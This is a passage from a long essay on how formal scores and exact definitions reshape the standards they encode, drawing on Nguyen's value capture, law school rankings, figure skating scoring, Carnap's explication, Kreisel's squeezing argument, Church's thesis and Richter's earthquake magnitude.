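British parliamentarians have worried that writing a convention down could change it. Crummey and Velasco Ibarra quote a joint committee that advised against codifying Parliament's conventions because a code might create a need for an adjudicator. They also quote a House of Lords committee's warning that the Sewel subsection could draw the courts into matters that had belonged to Parliament alone. The Civil Service Code has moved further towards becoming law than the Sewel Convention has, since it began as a written convention and later gained a basis in statute.

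The Sewel Convention went from a sentence in a debate to a memorandum in about three years. By 2016 it was in a statute, and lawyers were arguing about that statute in the Supreme Court later that year. But someone had to choose to take each of these steps, and the judges declined to enforce the convention as law. Writing a standard down therefore makes legislation easier but not inevitable.

A publisher who wants only a record of the editor's taste could guard against this by letting the editor overrule the score without giving a reason. That would be harder if the magazine's website calculated the score and sent rejections automatically, because the rule would then determine the outcome for most stories before the editor had read them. The same problem arises when governments encode statutes as software.

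## The view that scores change the people who use them

Even if the publisher lets the editor override rule B at any time, the editor may gradually stop wanting to. After a few years of seeing a score beside every story, the editor might look for good prose and originality and notice little else. The editor would still officially have the final say, but the score would have shaped the editor's taste.

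Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than the other things they cared about.

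On his account, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit statement of a value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
- That statement, in unmodified form, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

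It makes no difference whether they consented. But getting a value from someone else isn't enough, because people often adapt what they are given. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, and he then developed his own taste. Fitbit users can't adapt their step count in that way, because the manufacturer decides what counts as a step.

In wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently. Someone might enter a career for the joy of it and end up caring only about the money. In application capture, people describe their values as before, but use the score to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet look up an article's citations to judge whether it is good. The magazine's editor might still tell interviewers that a story has to feel alive, but check the score to decide whether one does. Asking people what they value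 would not reveal this kind of capture.

People can also use a score as a proxy without being captured, if they keep judging it by the value it was meant to serve. Someone who wants to feel better in their body might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether they do feel better, and keep, change or drop the target. Nguyen adds that many cases of capture start this way. People have told him that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about health.

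### Law schools and their applicants

His main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study how the magazine U.S. News & World Report changed American legal education by ranking law schools. They conducted more than 200 in-depth interviews with students, deans and other administrators, and read online discussions between applicants. They also did fieldwork, and *Rankings and Diversity* describes them sitting in the staff break room at an admissions fair.

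Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*, a summary from the book's publisher, reports that admissions officers felt pressure to prefer applicants with high test scores over those with other strengths. Graduates' employment counts towards a school's rank, so careers offices tracked graduates' jobs with money they could have spent on contacting employers. Schools with a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, and most of them gave up the mission.

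This need not mean that the people running the schools had changed their values. The politics website Good Authority explains that schools felt pressure to improve their numbers instead of doing what they judged best. Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al-Qaeda To Attack U.S. News* (2016) quotes Espeland and Sauder as saying that many deans and administrators had lost their jobs over the rankings. One dean compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, which suggests that this dean had not come to value them. Nguyen accepts that the schools may simply have been responding to bad incentives.

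He thinks the applicants are a clearer case of value capture. Before the rankings, choosing a school often made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most assumed that they should go to the best school they could get into, and that the ranking determined which school was best. Some were being practical, because employers also look at the rankings. But Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake, and the Russell Sage Foundation says that applicants came to see a school's rank as an expression of their own abilities.

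Practical applicants are hard to tell from captured ones by their choices, because both will prefer the school ranked 12th to the one ranked 20th. Their stated reasons don't settle it either. According to AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, students named teaching quality, class size and tuition among the most important influences on their choice, none of which counts in the rankings. These students may have kept their own values, or they may have been captured, saying they cared about teaching and then following the list. A better test would be whether an applicant would give up eight places in the ranking for better teaching or lower tuition.

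The Human Development Index may be a cleaner example. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments became very eager to climb its ranking although no concrete reward depended on it. The index's makers had published it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report.

### Putting unlike things on one scale

Espeland and another sociologist, Mitchell Stevens, use the word "commensuration" for measuring different kinds of things on a common scale. They argue that this not only describes the things but also creates a relation between them. Before rankings, a law school that trained corporate lawyers and one that trained community activists were just different kinds of school. Once a magazine ranks them 30th and 70th, one counts as forty places better than the other, and each can try to overtake the school ranked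 just above it.

This can happen even if a scoring function gets every verdict right. The magazine's editor only accepts or rejects stories. A story rated 8 and 7 and another rated 7 and 6 are both good enough, and the editor may never have asked which is better. Rule B gives them 7.48 and 6.48, which puts one ahead by a point. A different formula could accept the same stories but rank them differently. If the magazine prints the scores, its writers may start competing for places in a ranking the editor never had in mind.

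A common scale also sets a trade-off between qualities, as rules A and B each do between prose and originality. The editor's verdicts give some evidence about this trade-off near the cut-off, where a small change in a rating can turn a rejection into an acceptance, but none for stories well above it.

### Which harms survive perfect accuracy

Suppose rule B matches the editor's verdict on every possible story, and the editor comes to read only for the score. This can still be value capture, because Nguyen's definition says only that the explicit statement of a value is "typically" simplified. Nguyen suggests three ways value capture might be harmful, and two of them depend on the score being a poor fit.

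One is that very explicit values are unlikely to capture everything people care about. The other is that institutions design values to suit themselves. He borrows an example from Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big one was. Distant officials prefer acres, which are the same size everywhere but may or may not feed a family. In both cases the complaint is that the measure leaves out something that matters, so it does not apply to a score that is accurate on all possible cases. (The editor may also notice less in each story while reaching the same verdict. That would be a loss to the editor, but it wouldn't make the verdict wrong.)

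The remaining harm is a loss of autonomy. It may be good in itself for people to keep taking part in working out their own values, instead of agreeing once to a complete set. Even an accurate score would not prevent this loss. But Nguyen says in a footnote that he is more undecided about this argument than about the other two. A simpler version of the paper relied on it, and he found that he could not defend it against the philosophical literature on relational autonomy, which emphasises how much even autonomous people depend on others. Any condition strict enough to rule out getting one's values from a Fitbit may also rule out getting them from one's parents.

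In the preprint of *Value Capture*, Nguyen called deliberating about one's values "a central component of our autonomy". In the published paper, he argues instead that such deliberation is useful because it leads to values that fit better, though he still maintains in a footnote that devices like the Fitbit significantly undermine autonomy in deliberation.

One of his examples shows that a target can fit people's values poorly even when they have kept control over it. Humanities departments at his university agreed on targets to press for, including 5 per cent more faculty posts. He would have liked to include creative work, but the departments left it out because nobody could track it over the years. They had chosen the targets themselves, yet the targets still fitted their values badly. He calls this value swamping. An editor who reads only for a perfectly accurate rule B has the opposite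 problem, since the rule fits but the editor no longer has any part in deciding what it should be.

### A score that fits today and never changes

The published argument relies on what the philosopher Elijah Millgram calls practical induction. People try out a goal, notice whether living with it interests or bores them, and adjust it. John Dewey had a similar view of how people revise their ends. Nguyen began rock climbing by working his way up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself after he started looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with as much control as he could.

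Another climber's values might match the difficulty scale exactly, so that the harder a climb is, the more she likes it. She makes the scale her aim and stops asking what she wants from climbing. If she had kept asking, within five years she would have come to care more about graceful movement. Does that make the scale inaccurate?

A scale that matched her past judgments will become inaccurate if her taste changes anyway. If in five years she prefers an easy, graceful climb to a hard, clumsy one, the scale will still rank the hard one higher, and she will need a new scale. Rule B would become inaccurate in the same way if the magazine kept it after the editor had tired of polished prose.

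But the scale may prevent the change. If she never tries an easy route because it would earn her a low grade, she may never find out that she enjoys graceful movement. In five years she will still rank climbs by difficulty, and the scale will have matched her judgments accurately throughout.

Someone could reply that the scale is inaccurate about the verdicts she would have given, but this assumes that there is a fact about what she would have come to value. With different climbing partners, she might have come to love long mountain routes, or given up the sport. If Plott is right that people discover preferences they already have, she preferred graceful movement all along, so the scale never really fitted her. If experience helps to create preferences, there may be no single set of verdicts that the scale fails to match. Either way, a scale that fits her today and stops her from changing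 takes away her chance to learn from experience, and comparing the scale with her verdicts would never reveal this separate harm.

Part of the argument about fit holds even if the score is perfectly accurate, and it doesn't assume that autonomy is good in itself. The climber may spend years climbing with less pleasure than she could have had. But this harm is only a risk, because not every change of taste is an improvement, and someone who reconsidered her goals every week would never get good at climbing. She can also reduce the risk easily by treating the scale as a proxy and reviewing it from time to time. If she never reviews it but would have kept the same values anyway, only the argument from autonomy implies that she has lost something, and it is difficult to say what.

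### How a new scoring system changed skating

A change in figure skating's scoring affected the performances as well as the judges. For *Judging by the Rules*, Lom (2024) interviewed 33 skating insiders and 63 musicians to find out why the two fields judge competitions so differently. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair who had skated without a technical mistake. A French judge acknowledged that her federation had pressed her to favour the Russians in return for a Russian judge's support for the French ice dancers. An official who helped design the new scoring system said the International Olympic Committee had threatened to drop the sport unless it found a better way to measure skaters.

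| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | One mark out of 6.0 for the programme | A published value for each jump, spin or step sequence, adjusted for how well the skater performs it |
| Artistry | One mark out of 6.0 | Five marks out of 10, reduced to three in 2022 |
| Result | Based on how each judge ranked the skaters | Based on total points |

In the 2022 rules, a triple Lutz jump was worth 5.90 points and a quadruple Lutz 11.50. A coach can therefore compare the value of an extra turn in the air with what better choreography might earn. Spins earn more if the skater includes difficult positions or changes position, so skaters have a reason to do both, whether or not they suit the music. Lom reports that the new system devalued the artistic side of the sport, but she mentions this only in her conclusion, and the article does not compare programmes from before and after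 the change.

If she is right, the obvious explanation is that the new system is inaccurate about artistry, but even an accurate system could change which programmes people choose to skate. Suppose it ranked every possible programme exactly as the old judges would have. Skaters would still have changed their programmes, because they would know how many points each element could earn. They might all settle on the same few high-scoring combinations. The sport would then have lost much of its variety, even though the old judges would agree with the ranking of every programme.

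Such a change can also affect people's taste, because they learn it from what is available. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen describes the hundred-point scale for rating wine. Professional tasters score wines without food, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be dull with steak. High scores increase sales, so many winemakers now produce big, fruity wines that do well on their own but seldom react in interesting ways to food. People who grow up drinking them may never find out what they are missing. In the same way, if writers start writing for rule B, the editor may keep agreeing with it partly because no other kind of story arrives.

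The new skating system changed the judges' work too, giving them narrower questions to answer. At a training seminar in 2009, Lom heard an instructor tell officials, "Your job is to apply the rules, not interpret the rules." Yet judges still answer many of the questions by feel. Oldfather (2018), in *Aesthetic Judging*, points out that the written criteria in sports like skating use words such as "flow" and "artistry", which cannot specify exactly what a judge should reward. Judges fill the gaps with a standard they have absorbed by watching hundreds or thousands of performances.

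### What scores are good for

The reform was meant to make cheating harder, and preventing favouritism is one of the best reasons for explicit scores. A guitarist told Lom that a judge suspected of favouring a student can always say, "No, I just liked the way they sung." Numbers leave a record that others can check. At the 1974 Tchaikovsky Competition, a North Vietnamese judge reportedly gave the American violinist Eugene Fodor 5 points out of 25. When this came out, people complained of political bias.

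But people can expose favouritism without a detailed formula, or judges who adopt one as their idea of good skating. Looney (1996), in *Figure Skating Fairness*, used a statistical model to look for bias in marks from the old system, which judges had given largely by overall impression. A more elaborate system also does not always make judges easier to check. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes how, under the new rules, twelve anonymous judges scored each programme and a computer randomly chose nine judges whose scores would count. There were 220 possible panels of nine, and spectators could not tell which judge had given which mark.

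Scores can also help people do what they already want to do. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want to exercise more and find it hard to start. Nguyen accepts that this seems to work and could even increase their autonomy. He replies that value capture is still harmful because the values on offer fit people badly, however freely they accept them. That reply fails if the score fits perfectly. An editor who is tired at the end of a long day might use an accurate rule B to keep to their own standard and avoid rejecting a story they would have accepted in the morning.

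*The Score* puts more emphasis on control. In Audible's *Once you know "The Score," you'll see it everywhere*, an interview about the book, Nguyen says he worries that people will stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. He also calls value capture "the new bad faith", borrowing the existentialists' term for pretending to have no choice. In Nguyen's example, a 1948 cost-benefit analysis valued each day someone spent in a national park at 12.5 cents. Somebody had to choose that figure, but the calculations built on it made the result look objective. People could also use an accurate score to deny that they have a choice, but someone who remembers that a person chose the weights can use the score without pretending that it settles what to value.

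Some critics think Nguyen blames scores for a desire people already have. 俞 (2026), in *优绩主义者为什么不快乐？* ("Why are high achievers unhappy?"), argues that the craving for scores may be a person's own deepest desire, and that blaming the rules is a weak excuse. After all, Nguyen took up climbing to escape the pressures of his career and immediately began chasing grades there too. If he wanted high scores all along, the grades did not replace any richer value.

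His account of his career suggests that he wanted more than that. In Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls taking up philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life. He then became obsessed with publishing in highly ranked journals and wrote philosophy that bored him. His boredom is some evidence that he still cared about something the rankings did not measure. But people's memories of why they chose a career are not very reliable, and the objection identifies a real gap. To show that a score has captured someone, one has to know what they cared about before, as well as that they now care about the score.

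W. Eric Martin, who writes about board games, objects in *Book Review* (2026) that Nguyen frequently conflates games with other things. The distinction matters here because the rules of a game define what counts as winning, so there was no earlier standard of winning at chess for them to get wrong. Players also usually stop caring about the result soon after the game. Law school applicants, by contrast, had ideas about what made a school good before anyone published a ranking, and they have to live with their choice for years.

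Martin also quotes Nguyen's answer to how people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." Nguyen's earlier paper offers a partial answer, which he calls value federalism. People can share a single measure for goals that need mass cooperation, such as cutting carbon emissions, and keep their own standards for things like music or exercise. A magazine's taste in fiction seems to belong with music. If the magazine still needs a score, the publisher could send the editor a random tenth of all submissions without their scores, including some that rule B would reject. The editor would then keep reading stories that might change the editor's mind.

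## Exact replacements for inexact ideas

People sometimes want a score to change their standard, because a better standard is available. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves some purpose better. Scientists had been doing this for centuries before he set out the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

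His best example is warmth. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, quotes Carnap's imaginary history of the idea. People can at first only call things hot, warm or cold. Later they learn to say that one thing is warmer than another, and finally they measure temperature. Carnap judged such replacements by four tests:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they have used the old one. If one bath feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher.
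- Exactness: explicit rules say how to use the new concept and connect it to other scientific concepts. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept appears in many general laws. One law for temperature is PV = nRT, which connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- Simplicity: the definition and the laws are simple. Carnap thought this mattered least, and used it mainly to choose between candidates that did equally well on the other tests.

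The tests can conflict, and Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity to meet the others. He imagines entering a moderately heated room twice, once from an overheated room and once from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same temperature. We still accept temperature as a replacement for warmth. Carnap says we have learned to "let the scientific concept overrule the prescientific one", so people now say they thought the room was warmer but were wrong.

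That remark would have made no sense under the old meaning of "warmer", because the feeling was the standard. Once people accept the thermometer, they treat a mismatch between it and the feeling as an error in the feeling. Carnap's method therefore sets a new rule for using a word, and he noticed that "warmer" had changed its meaning as a result.

### Better or worse, but never correct

Zoologists went further with fish. In everyday speech, whales used to count as fish. Carnap gives the zoologists' concept a separate name, "piscis", and defines it as covering cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have chosen an exact concept closer to ordinary usage, with whales and seals included. But animals that merely live in water have little else in common, so there would have been few general truths to state about them. (Österblom doubts that the closer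 concept would have been as exact, since many animals spend only part of their lives in the sea.)

Carnap concluded that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not correct or incorrect, because the old concept is too inexact to determine a unique replacement. *Explication Defended* (Maher 2007) adds that the new definition cannot be wrong, since it only stipulates what the new term means. The explication can still fail if the new concept cannot do the old one's job. Several replacements may also do the job equally well. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) mentions two sets that can each define the number two, {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. These are different sets, so they can't both be the number two, but mathematicians can do arithmetic with either.

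The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition of a planet as a recent example. After astronomers found several objects resembling the known planets, nobody could say for certain which were planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round because of its own gravity, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Astronomers who called Pluto a planet in 2005 were not mistaken, because the rule that excluded it did not yet exist.

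Carnap allowed that some purposes may require a new concept to agree with the old one on every case. Brun treats this as a limiting case, in which the replacement is exactly as vague as the original. The replacement could still be useful, because an explicit definition connects the concept to others and lets people state generalisations with it. On this account, formalising a standard can change what people can do with it even if every verdict stays the same. But perfect agreement may be a disadvantage, since it prevents the new concept from correcting the old one.

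By these tests, rule B is a weak replacement for the editor's taste. It is exact and simple and agrees with the editor's four verdicts, but the same is true of rule A. Temperature gained its authority over sensation from the laws it appears in, and no known law uses the square root of prose times originality. If the score predicted which stories readers still remembered after ten years, the publisher would have a reason to follow it over the editor. Otherwise, the publisher would be giving up similarity to the editor's taste and getting little in return.

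### Whether a replacement changes the subject

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one cannot solve philosophical problems about the ordinary concept, because it changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the argument using warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong. So the plate seems to be neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because we can use a thermometer to check which of them misjudged the plate. But we still don't know which step in the argument about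 warmth was mistaken, or why it looked convincing.

Strawson also considered replacements designed to stay very close to the ordinary concept. To use one, a philosopher has to explain exactly how it resembles the original, which requires a careful description of the original. Strawson thought this description would be what clarified the ordinary concept, and the new concept would be only an aid.

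Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is crude but useful for a hundred purposes. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that people often wrongly believe they know how to use ordinary words. One of his examples was Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one of them, a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that he can never finish. Mathematicians can explain what goes wrong, because they have an exact account of how infinitely many distances can have a finite sum:

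1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Maher thinks the pocketknife reply fails because Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife. He argues instead that exact concepts can help us understand ordinary ones. A philosopher can restate an ordinary claim in exact terms, find out whether the exact version is true, and then check whether the argument for it still works when translated back into ordinary terms.

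Maher did this with the French philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that seeing something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all Fs are G. Trying to formalise the claim shows that it is incomplete, because the effect of the evidence depends on what one already knows. Maher restricted the claim to someone with no background evidence and proved the exact version false. The proof also made sense in ordinary terms, so he concluded that the ordinary claim was false too.

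Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, respond with a dilemma. If the exact concept differs a lot from the ordinary one, a proof about the exact concept may not apply to the ordinary one. If the difference is too small to affect the argument, the philosopher could have argued in ordinary terms from the start. They admit that using the exact concept may help someone think of the argument, but say that the formal work can then stay in a notebook.

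Nicod's claim had been in print for decades before formalising it revealed a gap that readers could easily miss. Formalising may be a detour, but one that reliably shows people what they have left out is worth teaching. But Pinder points out that this method needs both the exact and the inexact concept to be in use, so that results about one can inform the other. Maher has shown that an exact concept can help someone understand an inexact one, which is different from replacing it.

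Brun argues that whether the subject has changed depends on what people were using the concept for. Botanists' definitions of a berry exclude strawberries and blackberries but include bananas and aubergines. This may suit botanists, but it wouldn't help a cook who asked for berries. Rule B could likewise suit a publisher who needs to sort a thousand submissions. But if a young writer asked what the editor sees in a story, explaining rule B would change the subject, even if the rule matched all the editor's verdicts.

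### When a match looks provable

If Carnap is right, nobody can prove that an exact concept captures an inexact one. The logician Georg Kreisel found an argument that seems to do so for logical validity. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains how it works. Suppose we have an informal concept I and two exact concepts, S and N. Everything that is S is clearly I, and everything that is I is clearly N. Writing ⊆ for "is contained in", the extensions are related like this:

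S ⊆ I ⊆ N

Even a vague concept often has a precise sufficient condition, S, and a precise necessary condition, N. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. But if someone can also prove that everything that is N is S, then S, N and the informal concept must apply to exactly the same things, so the informal concept has no borderline cases.

The squeeze fails for the editor's taste. Rule A accepts every story that rule B accepts. If the editor agrees to accept everything rule B accepts and reject everything rule A rejects, the editor's standard lies between the two rules. That leaves the standard unsettled for ten pairs of ratings, including the pair 10 and 3. No proof can remove this gap, because the two rules give different verdicts on those pairs.

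Kreisel applied the squeeze to arguments in a simple formal language with words for "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". Informally, such an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, however we reinterpret its other words and whatever the world contains. This is still imprecise, because it doesn't say how large or strange a collection of things we may consider. The argument goes as follows:

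1. Whatever we can prove in a standard system of logic is informally valid. Each basic rule leads only from truths to truths under any reinterpretation, so a chain of such steps does too.
2. Whatever is informally valid has no counterexample in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A counterexample reinterprets an argument as being about numbers in a way that makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
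3. Whatever has no counterexample in the natural numbers is provable. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel first proved in 1929.

The argument "Everyone admires someone, so someone is admired by everyone" illustrates the second step. Suppose the people are numbers, and "x admires y" means that y is greater than x. The premise is then true, because every number has a greater one, but the conclusion is false, because no number is greater than every number. This is enough to show that the argument is invalid, however vague our idea of validity may be.

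The three steps give:

provable ⊆ informally valid ⊆ no counterexample in numbers ⊆ provable

So the three classes are the same. The formalisation is therefore accurate in every possible case, including arguments too long for anyone to write down. No psychologist could establish such accuracy by fitting a formula to a judge's ratings.

But Smith emphasises that Kreisel started from an idea that people had already made more precise. The argument "It is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese" counts as valid under the definition because its premise can never be true. Many people would reject it because the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion, and some logicians have developed systems that respect this objection. Smith thinks untrained intuition doesn't settle whether such arguments are valid.

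He therefore separates three levels. People start with jumbled intuitions about what follows from what. They sharpen these into an informal notion of validity, and could have sharpened them differently. Logicians then define validity exactly. Kreisel's argument connects the sharpened notion to the exact one. Smith criticises the philosopher Hartry Field for presenting the argument as a proof about the original intuitions.

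### Squeezing computability

A similar argument may work for computation. A function from numbers to numbers is computable, in the informal sense, if someone with unlimited time and paper could find its value for any number by following a finite list of simple instructions, without any ingenuity. In 1936, Alonzo Church proposed that these are exactly the recursive functions, a class with a precise mathematical definition. In the same year, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and it turned out to compute the same functions. The claim that the informal and exact notions coincide is called Church's thesis, or the Church–Turing thesis.

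People usually support Church's thesis by noting that nobody has found a counterexample and that quite different definitions pick out the same functions. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, argues that stronger support is possible. It is easy to show that every recursive function is computable, because a program for Turing's machine is a list of simple instructions. The hard part is finding an exact condition that every possible algorithm must meet.

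Turing's own description is too narrow for this. Someone calculating by hand may insert extra sheets of paper and throw others away, whereas the tape always has the same shape. Smith instead uses much looser conditions, which the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii had worked out about fifty years earlier:

- There are finitely many basic symbols.
- The symbols sit in cells, which can form any network as long as there is a limit on how many links lead out of each cell.
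- Each step changes only a patch of limited size, but it can rebuild everything in the patch, including the links.
- The next patch to be changed is within a fixed distance of the last one.
- There are finitely many instructions, each of finite length.

The limits can be as large as we like for any particular algorithm, so a single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy, which nobody would normally call a simple step. The conditions can allow this because they only have to include every algorithm, and they may include other procedures too. A procedure that broke them might require someone to distinguish infinitely many symbols, or to take in larger and larger areas at a glance, which is not what people mean by following simple instructions.

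Smith then completes the squeeze by proving that any function computable under these conditions is recursive. Each stage of the calculation is finite, so a single number can encode everything written down at that stage. Routine arithmetic turns the code for one stage into the code for the next. A recursive function can repeat this step until the calculation halts, then decode the answer.

Smith thinks this deserves to be called a proof, because mathematicians already accept other proofs about the informal notion of computability. But as with validity, the proof applies only once the informal notion is made somewhat more precise. Before mathematicians developed the theory, "computable" might have meant computable by a person or by a machine, and in practice or only in principle.

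Even a formal definition that matches a concept perfectly may not explain it. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses our intuitive idea of computability. Turing machines handle symbols, so we have to specify which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose we add a star to a number's name whenever the program with that number eventually halts. A machine could then find out whether any given program halts by looking for the star, although Turing proved that no machine can do this in general. To exclude such schemes, we have to require that the naming of numbers is itself computable. But that uses the idea we were trying to explain, so Rescorla considers the analysis circular.

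### Open texture

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro thinks most of the important decisions happen in the initial sharpening. He relies on the idea of open texture, which Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. *Open texture, rigor, and proof* (Zayton, 2022) quotes Waismann's example of a cat in the next room. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or could be revived after dying, the way people have used the word "cat" wouldn't settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. People expect some hard cases, such as whether a man of middling height is "tall", but the hard cases that come from open texture usually surprise them.

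Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were exempt. Shapiro (2025) disagrees in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*. One of his examples is the polyhedron, roughly a solid with flat faces. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler found that a polyhedron's number of corners, minus its number of edges, plus its number of faces, always seemed to be 2. Later mathematicians thought of solids that didn't fit this formula.

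| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | Corners − edges + faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Square pyramid | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) uses a classroom dialogue to reconstruct the argument over whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. If it is, it is a counterexample to Euler's theorem about polyhedra. Some students dismiss such solids as monsters that don't really count. Others restrict the theorem to simpler shapes, or accept that it is false and look for a more general one. Shapiro argues that there was no fact to discover about whether the frame was a polyhedron. Euclid had proved theorems about polyhedra without needing to settle the question. When the awkward cases appeared, mathematicians had to decide, and they learned a lot about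 geometry from more than one of the options.

Shapiro says the same about computability in the 1930s. Some functions are computable in principle, but finding their values even for small numbers would take more particles than the universe contains. Mathematicians later continued to debate whether this mattered. Another question concerned partial functions, which have no value for some numbers. Take the function that gives 1 for every program that eventually halts and has no value for the rest. It is computable by today's definition, because we can run the program and write down 1 if it stops. The logicians Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that a method for computing a function must also show when there is no value. By their definition this function isn't computable, because the method would have to identify the programs that never halt, which no method can do.

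Shapiro thinks nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s settled this question. Today's definition became standard because it was fruitful, which is one of Carnap's tests. Smith's squeeze doesn't help, because he applies it only to functions that have a value for every number.

Sometimes the informal idea contains principles that no exact concept can satisfy together. People used to think that a whole is always larger than its parts, and that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off exactly. But we can pair every whole number with its double, so by the second principle there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets kept the pairing principle and gave up the other. Shapiro cites work by Paolo Mancosu showing that one can consistently do the reverse,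 though the resulting theory is less elegant.

Following Waismann, Shapiro considers it too blurred a question whether the exact definitions "got things right" about earlier practice. That seems right for picture frames and partial functions, but a definition under which a cube was not a polyhedron, or addition was not computable, would have been wrong about earlier practice. Mathematicians followed that practice where it was settled and stipulated answers in some of the other cases. Pragmatists such as Dewey and Brandom regard this mixture as normal.

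The legislation is easy to miss afterwards because students now learn the standard definition of computability before they have strong opinions about partial functions, so their later intuitions tend to agree with it. As with the shopper and the detective, the agreement alone doesn't show which was adjusted to fit the other. Zayton argues that exact axioms can remove open texture from a mathematical concept, but only by restricting it. If he is right, something about the older idea is lost even when everybody accepts the new definition.

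### Earthquakes and well-being

A measure may have to leave something out to be useful. The philosopher Miguel Ohnesorge argued in 2025 that scientists succeeded in quantifying the size of earthquakes only by setting aside the values of people with a stake in the result. He was arguing against Anna Alexandrova, Mark Fabian and Eran Tal, who want measures to be built with the people concerned.

Most people care about earthquakes because of the harm they do. Intensity scales, such as the one named after Giuseppe Mercalli, grade what people feel and what happens to buildings. The same earthquake therefore has different intensities in different places. In 1935 Charles Richter proposed a scale of magnitude based on the trace an earthquake leaves on a standard seismograph, corrected for distance. A trace of one millimetre at 100 kilometres means a magnitude of 3, and each further point means a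 trace ten times as large. Seismologists now usually calculate magnitude from the earthquake's seismic moment:

seismic moment = stiffness of the rock × area of the fault that slipped × average distance it slipped

This formula does not measure harm. An earthquake of magnitude 8 under an empty ocean may hurt nobody, while one of magnitude 6 under a city can kill thousands. A scale that had to rank larger earthquakes as worse ones would be much less useful for studying faults. By Carnap's tests, seismologists gave up similarity for exactness and fruitfulness.

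Well-being is a harder case for this approach. A charity that wants to know whether its clients are doing well has to decide how much a steady income matters compared with time with their children. If researchers decide this alone, they put their own values into the measure, and the clients have good reason to object. Involving the clients may also help settle the standard, if people construct some of their values only when someone asks. But the clients may disagree with one another, or agree on a measure that gives erratic results or is too local to compare with anything else.

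Ohnesorge's example is a good reason to doubt that every measure should be built with the people it affects, but a weaker reason to leave them out when measuring how well their lives are going. How far a fault slips doesn't depend on what anyone values, so seismologists could still measure it after they had set harm aside. A researcher who set aside everything the clients valued might be left with income or blood pressure, which are worth measuring but shouldn't be presented as measures of how well the clients' lives are going.

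Magnitude also never had to replace intensity. Engineers still use intensity to describe how badly an earthquake shook a particular place, so seismologists could define size for their own purposes without denying that a small earthquake can badly damage a town. A publisher could likewise use rule B's score to compare one year's submissions with another's and let the editor judge which stories are good.

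## Pragmatist answers: Dewey and Brandom

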